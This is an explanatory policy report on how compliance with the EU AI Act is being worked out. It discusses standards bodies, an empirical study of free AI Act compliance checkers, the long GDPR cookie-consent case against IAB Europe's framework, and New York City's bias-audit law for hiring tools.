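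Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Ombudsman wrote to the Commission that important issues remained, especially the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure that the standards organisations work more openly. However, in a case about how the Commission oversees privately written harmonised standards, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of these standards before approving them.

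Industry's influence is a good reason to open the committee to more groups, but not to prefer vendors' templates. A vendor can write a template without holding a public enquiry or a vote, submitting it to the Commission for review, or involving trade unions or consumer groups. EU case law also gives the public a right to see the text of a harmonised standard once the Commission has cited it, whereas a vendor can keep its controls behind a paywall.

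### Three questions of fact

Some people want private firms to turn the law into compliance templates, while others fear that those templates will become the law by default. A third group would delay the duties until official standards exist, and a fourth would have public bodies write the specifications. These groups disagree partly about who should decide how many qualified people a hiring tool may reject, and no study can settle that question. But each view also depends on facts that researchers can check.

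The case for delay is weaker if most templates and compliance checkers describe the duties correctly, because firms can start work now. If the tools often get the duties wrong, a firm may be worse off using one than relying on the text of the Act alone, and official guides become more urgent.

**Do authorities correct bad templates?** Defenders of private templates can tolerate some bad ones if regulators find and reject them. Edelman's theory predicts that regulators will instead come to accept whatever most firms do. Official documents will also achieve less if authorities accept any completed form, public or private.

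The case for publishing specifications early depends on whether the first interpretations of the law persist after an official standard arrives. If firms then abandon their templates, a late standard causes little more than some repeated work. If firms keep the old tests, or the standard's writers copy them, whoever writes the first usable document has a lasting advantage. In that case, public bodies would do better to publish something imperfect early than something thorough in 2028.

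## Whether compliance tools reflect what the law says

A firm that wants to prepare before the standards arrive may start with a *compliance checker*, an online tool that takes answers about an AI system and reports which legal duties apply to it. If the result is wrong, the firm could spend a year on the wrong duties or conclude that it has none. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) presents what they describe as the first empirical study of these tools. Most of the checkers covered the Act's risk categories, but many left out the resulting duties.

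### Twelve free checkers

The researchers searched for tools as a software developer might, using Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT. They found 45 and inspected them in September 2025. They kept the 12 that were open to the public, had a fair number of users, carried out an assessment and used the final text of the Act. Six came from companies, two from non-profits and two from academic researchers. The other two were the European Commission's checker and a chatbot by an independent developer. One of the non-profit checkers had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

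Eight of the tools are questionnaires. In six of these, each question depends on the previous answers, and in the other two, every user gets the same questions. Of the remaining four tools, two are chatbots and two analyse technical material, such as benchmark results or a model's documentation.

The researchers then wrote six scenarios, one for each main branch of the Act:

- an employer that uses emotion recognition at work, which the Act bans;
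- a provider of software that screens CVs, which is high-risk;
- a shop with a customer service chatbot, which has transparency duties;
- a company that sells access to a general-purpose model;
- a firm that uses a spam filter, which carries minimal risk;
- a developer of a model used only for research, which the Act exempts.

They answered all eight questionnaires for each scenario and collected the 48 resulting reports. Two people examined the tools separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

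### Good coverage of categories, poor coverage of duties

To measure coverage, the researchers looked for 18 articles of the Act in each tool's questions and results.

| Subject | Article | Tools covering it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 5 | 10 |
| High-risk classification | 6 | 10 |
| Transparency to the public | 50 | 9 |
| Which general-purpose models pose systemic risk | 51 | 9 |
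| Duties on general-purpose models | 53 and 55 | 7 and 6 |
| AI literacy of staff | 4 | 6 |
| General list of provider duties | 16 | 6 |
| Deployer duties | 26 | 5 |
| Risk management, data, documentation, information for deployers, human oversight | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 5 each |
| Logging | 12 | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | 4 |
| Fundamental rights assessment | 27 | 3 |
| Registration | 49 | 3 |

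None of the eight questionnaires covered Article 15. The provider of the hypothetical CV tool could complete all of them and learn that its product is high-risk, but would get no help working out what "appropriate" accuracy means. The two chatbots and the two technical tools did cover the article. However, the chatbots can discuss almost any provision if the user asks, and the technical tools omit the banned practices and the high-risk classification.

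Coverage can overstate how well a tool reflects the law, because a tool can mention an article without explaining it correctly. It is also a little unfair to tools that promise only to classify a system. But a user could mistake the classification for a full list of duties. A city council using the CV tool could miss the fundamental rights assessment, which nine of the 12 checkers leave out.

Classification is easier to automate because a few facts about a system's use often decide it. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI system that looks up relevant text before it answers, and the system recognised 89% of the prohibited scenarios and 88% of the high-risk ones. A firm whose product resembled one of the 12% of high-risk scenarios it missed might never look at Articles 9 to 15.

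The questionnaires also often left unclear whose duties they were listing. Only four of the eight produced reports that stated the user's role, such as provider or deployer. An employer that buys the CV tool could therefore get a report listing the provider's duties, including technical documentation it has no means of writing.

### Hedged answers and few instructions

Tao and colleagues measured how definite the reports were by calculating the share of sentences in each report that contained a hedge. To identify hedges, they used 213 cues of doubt or conditions taken from earlier language research. The average share was 65%, compared with between 13% and 23% in the texts that the earlier researchers had studied, which included scientific papers.

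The comparison is loose, because legal guidance needs more conditions than a scientific paper does. The count also treats a precise condition and a vague "may" alike, and the average gives every report equal weight although their lengths vary widely. The most hedged tool, from the consultancy Statworx, had a rate of 92%, but its reports averaged only about three sentences, so one more "may" could move a report's score by about 30 points.

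Some of the hedging was still unhelpful. One report on a general-purpose model included the statement that high-risk obligations "may apply directly or indirectly" but didn't explain how the user could find out whether they did. The researchers suggest that a report should give its current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the conclusion would change once the user supplied it.

The second measure was whether the reports gave users instructions. The researchers checked the 220 sentences containing a word such as "must", "should" or "need" and found that 168 (76%) did not. A typical one, "You need to follow these transparency obligations under Article 50", names a duty without explaining how to meet it. If statements of duties also count as useful guidance, the share of unhelpful sentences falls to 15%. The reports were therefore reasonably good at naming duties but poor at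 turning them into tasks, which is what vendors claim their control libraries and documentation forms do.

The European Commission's checker had the second-highest hedge rate, at 83%. Every sentence of its report on the spam filter contained a hedge, even though official guidance treats spam filters as posing minimal or no risk. Across all six scenarios, none of its "must" or "should" sentences gave an instruction. Commercial motives cannot explain these faults, but the Commission may have reason to be cautious, since firms could treat a definite answer from it as a ruling. Tao and colleagues still counted the checker among the three strongest overall, because it classified systems, cited articles, guided users through the questions and let them keep the result.

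### Tools that gave the wrong answer

The least hedged tool contained one of the clearest legal errors. The TÜV Risk Navigator, which carries the name of a German product-testing brand, classifies a system as prohibited if the user selects "real-time biometric identification". The Act's ban covers only real-time remote identification in public places for law enforcement. A stadium operator that uses such a system for its own purposes is outside this ban, though the system would normally be high-risk.

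To reach the high-risk questions, the operator has to select "none of the practices mentioned", which is untrue. A user who answers honestly may abandon a lawful product. Users who have learned to click past the question may also click past it when a ban applies. A rival checker from the company trail avoided the problem by including public places and law enforcement in its question. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

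Given the same prompt, a chatbot called EU AI Act Insight classified an AI system as prohibited when the chatbot ran on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. The researchers considered the second answer correct. A firm that saved the first answer could later find that the chatbot's classification had changed because someone had updated the underlying model.

In another conversation, the chatbot changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The new answer was better, but a user could also push a chatbot away from a correct answer that was inconvenient. The study reports these as individual examples, so it does not show how often either problem occurs.

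Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *TESSA*, compared a custom version of ChatGPT they built for small firms with ordinary ChatGPT on 100 questions. They gave the custom version instructions and reference material on the Act, and both chatbots used GPT-5. An experienced AI lawyer judged 71 of the custom chatbot's answers fully in line with the expected ones, 27 partly in line and two wrong. For ordinary ChatGPT, the counts were 70, 30 and zero.

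The extra material made the answers clearer but not more reliable. The lawyer rated 99 of the custom chatbot's answers strong for clarity, compared with 92 for ordinary ChatGPT, but only 53 strong for legal alignment, compared with 67. A small firm would notice the clarity more easily than the legal weakness. An earlier review, done with help from a language model, gave higher legal ratings than the lawyer did, finding 90 and 83 answers fully in line, so a vendor that uses AI to grade its own tool could overstate the tool's quality.

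Both chatbots gave stable answers to 98 of the questions when Sillberg and colleagues asked each question three times. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues' example, because the model had changed in that case. However, the expected answers came partly from a guide that Sillberg and colleagues had written, so the scores partly measure agreement with their reading of the Act.

### Why nobody has a definitive answer key

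Tao and colleagues did not try to establish the legally correct answer for every result, because it can depend on detailed facts and exceptions. They found wrong verdicts, but without a correct answer for every result, they could not calculate an error rate from these or from their figures on coverage and wording.

Even people with legal training would find it hard to write an answer key. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring software. Each excerpt concerned one of Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15. Three people from a team of law students, graduates and qualified lawyers then scored how likely it was that each system complied, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

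The reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed most about data governance and about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One excerpt on risk management in credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in how strict the reviewers were, since leaving out the harshest and the most lenient raises agreement to 0.786.

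The best of ten language models came within one point of the median human score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. AI can therefore match a typical reviewer's scores quite well, and newer models may do better. But if reviewers disagree about what Article 15 requires, matching the median score does not show that an authority would accept the system. The reviewers and models also judged only written descriptions, so they could not detect a system that performed worse than described.

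The checker study has other limits. It covered only free services, and it measured wording only in the eight questionnaires. Tao and colleagues did not report how often their two annotators agreed before discussing their differences. They also filled in the questionnaires themselves, and a small firm might misunderstand more of the questions. They have no data on what users did after reading their reports. A vague report wastes only a few minutes if the firm then calls a lawyer, but a firm that files it as proof of compliance may be in trouble. The researchers warn of a "false sense of compliance" but did not measure whether users had one.

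### Paid platforms remain untested

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of paid governance platforms, such as commercial control libraries. These cover far more duties than a free questionnaire, so they may be much better, but paywalls make them hard for independent researchers to inspect.

The closest public case is that of Delve, a US start-up that automates compliance with security and privacy rules. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence for customers' security audits and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. The audits covered SOC 2, an American framework for protecting customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international standard on information security. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve disputed the claims and attributed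 similarities between its reports to standard industry templates.

These are allegations, and they do not involve the AI Act. But Delve's reply points to a general difficulty. If honest reports from a template look nearly identical, a buyer cannot tell from the wording whether anyone did the work they describe. An outsider would have to look at the evidence for each control.

### Testing a real system against a catalogue

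A detailed assessment can improve a system even if it has no legal force. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tested emotion recognition software from an art installation in which a film changes in response to the viewer's facial expression, captured by a webcam. They used Fraunhofer's AI assessment catalogue, a long questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They had time to assess only reliability and fairness.

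They first rebuilt the original model, which was about 54% accurate at choosing between anger, fear, calm and surprise. Technical tests revealed that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, a problem the accuracy figure had hidden. Assigning equal probability to all four emotions would give 25%. The images also had no labels for age, sex or race, so nobody could compare results across those groups.

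The researchers then designed a larger model, added photographs and used software to estimate the missing labels. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above the catalogue assessment's 60% threshold, and average confidence rose to 78.7%. Some of the gain may come from the new photographs, because the two accuracy figures come from different test images. Still, the researchers changed the product in response to the assessment, as defenders of templates hope developers will. But they had no customers waiting for a launch, and a company might have been less willing to rebuild its model.

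The improved system passed on both reliability and fairness. Its accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between men and women and by 7.85 points between the best- and worst-served racial groups. Accuracy was 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers accepted this gap because they could not find more photographs of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses.

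This judgement may be sensible for an art installation, but it shows how much a pass depends on the assessor. The paper does not explain why 60% accuracy is enough or how large a gap between groups would be too large. A provider that wanted to launch could describe the group its system handles least accurately as outside the main audience.

Autischer and colleagues say that the result does not establish conformity with the AI Act. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the Act was final, and it is not a harmonised standard. The assessment also skipped four of the catalogue's six areas and did not follow the Act's procedure, which ends with an EU declaration of conformity. A provider would still need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. It would first have to check that the intended use was legal, because the Act bans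 emotion recognition at work and in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Because the system is biometric, the provider would also need an assessment by a notified body as long as it had no harmonised standards or common specifications to apply.

### Earlier problems with official tools

Faulty assessment tools predate the AI Act. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, concentrating on questionnaires, frameworks and software that governments and international organisations had published or promoted. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* puts the number of tools at 18.

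Seven of the 18 tools (more than 38%) mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that academic research had found problematic. The measures concerned fairness and explainability (how well people can understand why a system produced a result), and some tools applied them outside the setting they were designed for. The percentage overstates the problem somewhat if it includes tools that only mentioned a measure. But the reviewers also found at least 12 entries in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools that did the same, so a firm could pick up a poor test from a source it had good reason to trust.

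VentureBeat noted that some of the methods came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build many of the systems the tools measure. A public body can therefore spread a private company's test without writing its own template. Kaye and Dixon recommended that publishers document their tools, check their quality and prevent conflicts of interest.

Later work suggests that checks before publication are not enough. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compared how Canada, Chile and Singapore used their tools and concluded that some flaws become visible only in practice. Canada's government has repeatedly revised the criteria, requirements and risk scoring of its assessment for automated decisions, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The government also publishes completed assessments, and an immigration lawyer has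 used them to examine systems that affect clients' cases.

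## Cookie consent under the GDPR

The Canadian government can revise its own assessment when it finds a flaw, but if a private body wrote the form, an authority has to notice the flaw and then find someone it can order to fix it. Cookie pop-ups show how long this can take. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, and many websites installed ready-made software to meet its consent rules. Much of that software followed an advertising trade body's reading of the law. A regulator first ruled against the trade body three years and eight months after the GDPR began to apply, and the courts took another three years to confirm most of the ruling.

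### What the law requires and what websites installed

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what a person wants. People must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action, and must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. An older law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a website to get consent before storing or reading anything on a visitor's device that the service does not strictly need. A cookie that remembers a shopping basket is exempt, but one that tracks people for advertising needs consent.

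Some GDPR consent rules are clear, such as the recitals' ban on pre-ticked boxes. Others raise questions of interpretation, such as whether consent is "freely given" when the accept button is on the first page of a pop-up and the reject button is on the second. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites British guidance that this design breaks the rules, but *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Italian regulator has discouraged giving the two options an equal path.

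Websites often collect consent through a consent management platform, which is software from vendors such as OneTrust and Cookiebot. When someone opens a page, the platform looks for an earlier choice stored on the device. If it finds none, it shows a pop-up and records the answer. It then passes the answer to the website's advertising systems, including the automated auctions that sell ad space while the page loads.

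Many of these products share a template, the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF). IAB Europe, the trade body for online advertising, developed it in 2017 and launched version 1.1 a month before the GDPR applied, according to *EU digital advertising*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The framework has a standard list of purposes, such as choosing personalised advertisements. The consent platform encodes the visitor's choices in a string of characters, the TC String, which advertising companies read to find out what they may do. Rijo (2026), in *Global Vendor List*, reported 953 companies on the framework's register in October 2026.

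Estimates of the framework's reach differ widely. In *Decision against IAB Europe consent banners should shake up entire tracking ads industry* (2022), the consumer organisation BEUC said it was used on more than 80% of European websites and apps. Hogan Lovells gives a figure of up to 80%, but for the advertising auctions. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) cites studies that found the framework on only 6–12% of the websites they sampled. So it was probably the norm in the auctions but not on the web as a whole.

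The framework's most disputed feature was that, before 2023, advertising companies joining it could claim "legitimate interest" as their legal basis for personalising advertisements. The GDPR lets companies use personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that the person's own rights and interests do not override. A company could therefore keep personalising advertisements after a visitor refused consent, because it had never relied on consent. Aziz and Wilson cite two studies that found advertisers using legitimate interest to ignore refusals on more than 70% of the sampled websites.

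### What researchers found in the pop-ups

Nouwens and colleagues studied cookie consent pop-ups in September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR began to apply. Their program visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK, then still in the EU, and found 680 that used pop-ups from five leading vendors. A site passed if visitors had to take a clear action to consent, rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting it, and no optional box was already ticked.

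Only 80 sites (11.8%) passed. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the site as consent, and 56.2% had pre-ticked boxes. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% made rejecting as easy as accepting. The choice of vendor mattered a great deal. Of the 80 passing sites, 73 used Quantcast, while only seven of the 401 sites using the other four vendors passed.

Even the sites that passed may have broken the law in ways the program could not detect, such as describing a purpose too vaguely. Sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. Where sites also described those companies, the descriptions averaged almost 8,000 words per site, which would take about half an hour to read.

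The researchers then tested how much the design affected people's answers. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to websites as they browsed normally. Each person answered each of eight designs four times. Taking the reject button off the first page raised the share of people who accepted everything by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or the companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

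The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so the exact figures may not apply to Europeans in general. But they probably knew more about privacy than most people do, and 93% of their interactions still never went past the first page. A website can therefore change people's answers by moving one button, even if it offers every choice the law requires.

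Some faults were invisible to visitors. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) compared visitors' choices with the signals that websites sent through IAB Europe's framework. Nouwens and colleagues, citing an early version of the study, report that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor chose. A closer review of 560 sites found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them, and 7.7% of consent platforms ignored the visitor's answer.

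Website owners configure their own pop-ups, so they caused some of these failures, but vendors influenced their choices. *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs* (Toth, Bielova and Roca, 2022) examined the set-up process. According to Dimova and colleagues, the study showed that some vendors used manipulative designs there too, steering owners towards pop-ups that protected privacy less. Nouwens and colleagues found that popular set-up tools let owners count scrolling or browsing as consent even after the owners had asked the software to detect visitors from the EU.

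Vendors have a commercial reason to do this. Dimova and colleagues point out that some sell "consent optimisation", which includes testing different designs against each other, and that a vendor whose pop-ups get more people to accept has an advantage over its rivals. Critics of private templates expect vendors to compete on leniency in this way, and it fits Waldman's argument about privacy vendors.

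### The case against IAB Europe

The Belgian Data Protection Authority received complaints about the framework in 2019. Its decision of 2 February 2022 depended on the concept of a *controller*, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Controllers bear most GDPR duties, and several organisations can be joint controllers if they make these decisions together.

The Belgian authority held that the TC String was personal data, that IAB Europe was a joint controller of it, and that IAB Europe was jointly responsible for what advertising companies did with people's data afterwards. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to produce a compliance plan. It also ordered IAB Europe to delete data already processed under the framework and audit the participating companies, as Hunton's *Belgian DPA finds IAB Europe Transparency and Consent Framework in violation*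 describes. All the other national authorities concerned approved the decision.

IAB Europe appealed, saying it only managed a framework and could not identify the people whose choices the strings recorded. The Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, ruled in September 2022 that the authority had not properly investigated whether the string was personal data. The court then referred questions on that issue and on IAB Europe's role to the EU Court of Justice.

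On 7 March 2024, in case C-604/22, the Court of Justice held that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as the IP address of the user's device. IAB Europe also appeared to be a joint controller when websites recorded people's preferences, though the Belgian court still had to verify this, according to PwC's summary of the ruling, *ECJ*. The Court held that IAB Europe was not automatically responsible for later uses of the data. It did not rule on whether the framework or its pop-ups complied with the GDPR.

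On 14 May 2025 the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds and replaced it with its own. The Belgian DPA's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) reports that the court confirmed the fine and agreed that IAB Europe was a joint controller of the strings. The court noted that IAB Europe set the framework's purpose, imposed binding technical rules and could exclude companies that broke them. But it rejected the finding that IAB Europe was also responsible for what happened entirely within the advertising auctions.

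The court upheld findings that IAB Europe had no legal basis for processing people's preferences, had informed them poorly and had not done enough to check that consent signals were valid. IAB Europe had also failed to keep the required records, assess the risks or appoint a data protection officer.

Both sides claimed to have won. MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025) quotes Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties as saying that the consent system "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans". IAB Europe (2025) emphasised that the court had held it responsible only for the strings. Each claim is partly right. The court found that the framework had broken the law, but Hogan Lovells notes that the case concerned versions up to 2.0, which IAB Europe had since replaced.

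### What changed in the framework, and when

The main correction came before either court's judgment. IAB Europe launched version 2.2 on 16 May 2023, and it replaced all older versions on 20 November. IAB Europe's *FAQ* (2025) lists the changes:

- Advertising companies can no longer claim legitimate interest for personalising advertisements or content.
- Plain descriptions with examples replace the legal text about each purpose.
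- Companies must declare which kinds of data they collect and how long they keep them.
- The first page of the pop-up must show how many companies want to use the visitor's data.
- Visitors must be able to reopen the pop-up and withdraw consent easily.

IAB Europe calls these changes voluntary because the Belgian authority had suspended the deadline for carrying out the plan. But IAB Europe had drafted most of them for that plan, which the authority had ordered, so the 2022 decision probably caused or at least hastened them. The changes do not include a reject button on the first page, which made a large difference in the 2019 experiment.

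The table shows the number of full months from 25 May 2018 to each step. It includes a French decision against Google and Meta, which concerned their own pop-ups rather than the framework.

| Step | Date | Time since the GDPR applied |
|---|---|---|
| French authority penalises Google and Meta for making it harder to reject cookies than to accept them | 31 December 2021 | 3 years 7 months |
| Belgian authority rules against IAB Europe | 2 February 2022 | 3 years 8 months |
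| IAB Europe launches version 2.2 | 16 May 2023 | 4 years 11 months |
| Version 2.2 replaces all older versions | 20 November 2023 | 5 years 5 months |
| EU Court of Justice rules | 7 March 2024 | 5 years 9 months |
| Market Court confirms the fine and most findings | 14 May 2025 | 6 years 11 months |
| Market Court annuls the approval of IAB Europe's plan | 7 January 2026 | 7 years 7 months |

In the last of these rulings, the Market Court found that the Belgian authority had approved the plan in January 2023 without giving IAB Europe a chance to comment. The plan also covered activities for which IAB Europe was not responsible. IAB Europe (2026) said the authority would have to make a new, narrower decision. Both of the authority's decisions in the case failed on appeal at least partly because of its procedural mistakes, so those mistakes account for some of the delay.

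IAB Europe's chief executive, Townsend Feehan, argued after the 2022 decision that the authority should have offered guidance instead. An early policy discussion "would have saved a lot of wear and tear", Feehan said in Digiday's *'It was surprising'*. That might have been quicker, but it would have required the trade body to give up a legal basis its members found useful.

### Whether websites changed

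Dimova and colleagues used web archives to replay old versions of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Of these sites, 2,479 had a detectable cookie banner throughout. The share of those banners with both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94% to 30.66%.

This is a large improvement, but after six years more than two-thirds of the banners still had no reject option that the researchers' tool could find. The tool also missed about a third of the banners without one, so the true figure may be worse. The 30.66% is not comparable with the 11.8% from 2019, because Dimova and colleagues counted a reject option on any page of the pop-up and did not check for pre-ticked boxes. They cite a 2025 study by Nouwens and other colleagues, which found that 15% of pop-ups on leading websites in several countries were minimally compliant. That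 study's measure is closer to the one used in 2019, and its result suggests much slower progress, though the samples differ.

Enforcement seems to have helped. The number of reject buttons in France rose soon after the French authority penalised Google and Meta, and again after Google announced a new design in April 2022. The researchers saw no similar rise after the authority published its recommendation on cookies in 2020 or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. This counts against Feehan's preference for guidance. Across countries, however, reject buttons correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42), though this may be because countries that publish guidance care more about privacy. One of the researchers also works for the French authority.

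Complaints also helped. In May 2021 the privacy group noyb complained to 500 websites that used OneTrust's software, and 42% had fixed the problems it raised by August. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

Dimova and colleagues conclude that website owners drove most of the improvement and that vendors responded little to regulators. Banners that owners built themselves improved at about the same times as vendors' banners. If a vendor had changed its defaults or stopped supporting unlawful designs, nearly all its customers should have gained a reject button at about the same time, but this never happened.

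The evidence leaves the vendors' role partly unclear. By 2024, 55% of Cookiebot's banners and 49% of OneTrust's had a reject option, compared with 27% of banners that site owners built themselves. The products may help, or careful owners may be more likely to buy them. Cookiebot's biggest improvement also came before the French penalties. In either case, about half of the two vendors' banners still failed the basic test of offering a reject option.

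A correctly designed pop-up is useful only if advertisers receive the user's choice and act on it. Aziz and Wilson tested this in late 2025 on 7,896 websites visited from California, where people have a legal right to opt out of the sale of their data. They looked at newer standards from the advertising industry's technical body. Of the advertisers they observed, 82.7% never received a signal in either of the two standard formats, and opting out barely reduced the number of advertising files that loaded. The results show that wide adoption of a standard format does not ensure proper use, though they do not measure compliance with the GDPR.

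Manipulative designs also keep changing. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) describes nine newer kinds, including fake opt-outs and obstacles to withdrawing consent. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (October 2026) concludes that much of the market's innovation has moved away from the aims of EU law on privacy and user safety.

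### What the case suggests about AI templates

The Belgian authority examined the industry's template and found it unlawful, the authorities in other countries agreed, and the courts confirmed most of the findings. Edelman's theory would predict that the authorities would defer to the template instead. Sharing a template also made the correction easier to spread, because when the template changed, hundreds of advertising companies lost the option of claiming legitimate interest for personalisation. Without a shared template, regulators might have had to pursue them one at a time.

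But the old reading determined how companies handled people's data for about five years. Someone who clicked "reject" in 2020 gained nothing from a change in 2023, because companies had already used their data. The formal meaning of the law did not move towards the template, but for most of that time the template affected visitors more than the law did.

Vague law explains only part of this. The industry interpreted the GDPR as allowing it to rely on legitimate interest and to put the reject button on the second page. But the GDPR explicitly ruled out pre-ticked boxes, and more than half of the sites in the 2019 study used them anyway. A more precise text would not have helped there, because too few authorities were checking.

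Faulty AI templates may be harder to correct than faulty cookie consent templates. Researchers could test thousands of cookie pop-ups by visiting websites, but visiting a provider's website does not reveal how many qualified people its hiring tool wrongly rejects. Authorities may also lack the legal basis they had against IAB Europe, which was liable because it helped decide how others processed personal data. Under the AI Act, a vendor does not become a provider or deployer just by writing a template. An authority could penalise the hiring tool's provider, but it might have no power to make the vendor change the template that other providers use.

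People disagree about whether organisations that write industry standards should be liable for them. IAB Europe warned that treating it as a controller would have serious consequences for standard-setting organisations everywhere. Iesha White of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads told Digiday that the 2025 ruling set a precedent for "greater accountability of industry standards organizations". Liability gives these organisations a reason to be careful, but it could also discourage them from publishing templates that firms need.

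Correction should come sooner under the AI Act, mainly because providers will be able to switch to cited standards. The GDPR never relied on harmonised standards, so website owners had no official specification to adopt instead. Regulators could only press IAB Europe to revise its framework, which is still in use.

Where the standards set no threshold, authorities and courts would again be responsible for correcting private ones. If they took as long as they did in the IAB Europe case, counting from 2 December 2027, the first decision would come in August 2031 and the main court judgment in November 2034.

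## Hiring audits and accessibility software in the United States

Those dates matter only if an authority looks for problems. New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of their automated hiring tools since July 2023, but the city agency in charge reviewed few of them and missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did pursue accessiBe, which sold software that was supposed to make websites usable by disabled people, and the company had to pay $1 million.

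### What New York's rules fixed

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies how to measure bias.

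For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the same as the selection ratio in the CV tool example. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. If groups A and B in that example were men and women, the audit would show ratios of 1.00 and 0.80, but it would not have to show that the tool rejected half of the qualified women.

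For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 20 and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

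The rules for Local Law 144 set no minimum impact ratio. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The employer could use this tool under Local Law 144 after publishing the result, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. But the employer still hires the auditor. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

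A fixed formula is easy to turn into a product. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company, Eticas, built to automate these audits. Eticas adapted its broader bias-auditing method to the tests in the law.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The New York City Administrative Code covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in employment decisions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule narrows this to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

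An employer is therefore covered if it gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but not if it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule another conclusion. This holds even if the software and the rejected applicants are the same in both cases. Outsiders cannot see which weights an employer uses.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether the public could find the required audits and notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). They found both for only 11 employers.

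These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations when an employer's documents are missing:

- it uses no automated hiring tool;
- it does not know about the law;
- it has decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- it is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one;
- it has an audit but has chosen not to publish it;
- it sends the notice to applicants by email or post;
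- it has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are violations and others are not, but outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that responded to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law may have changed some employers' behaviour in ways that a count of published audits would not show.

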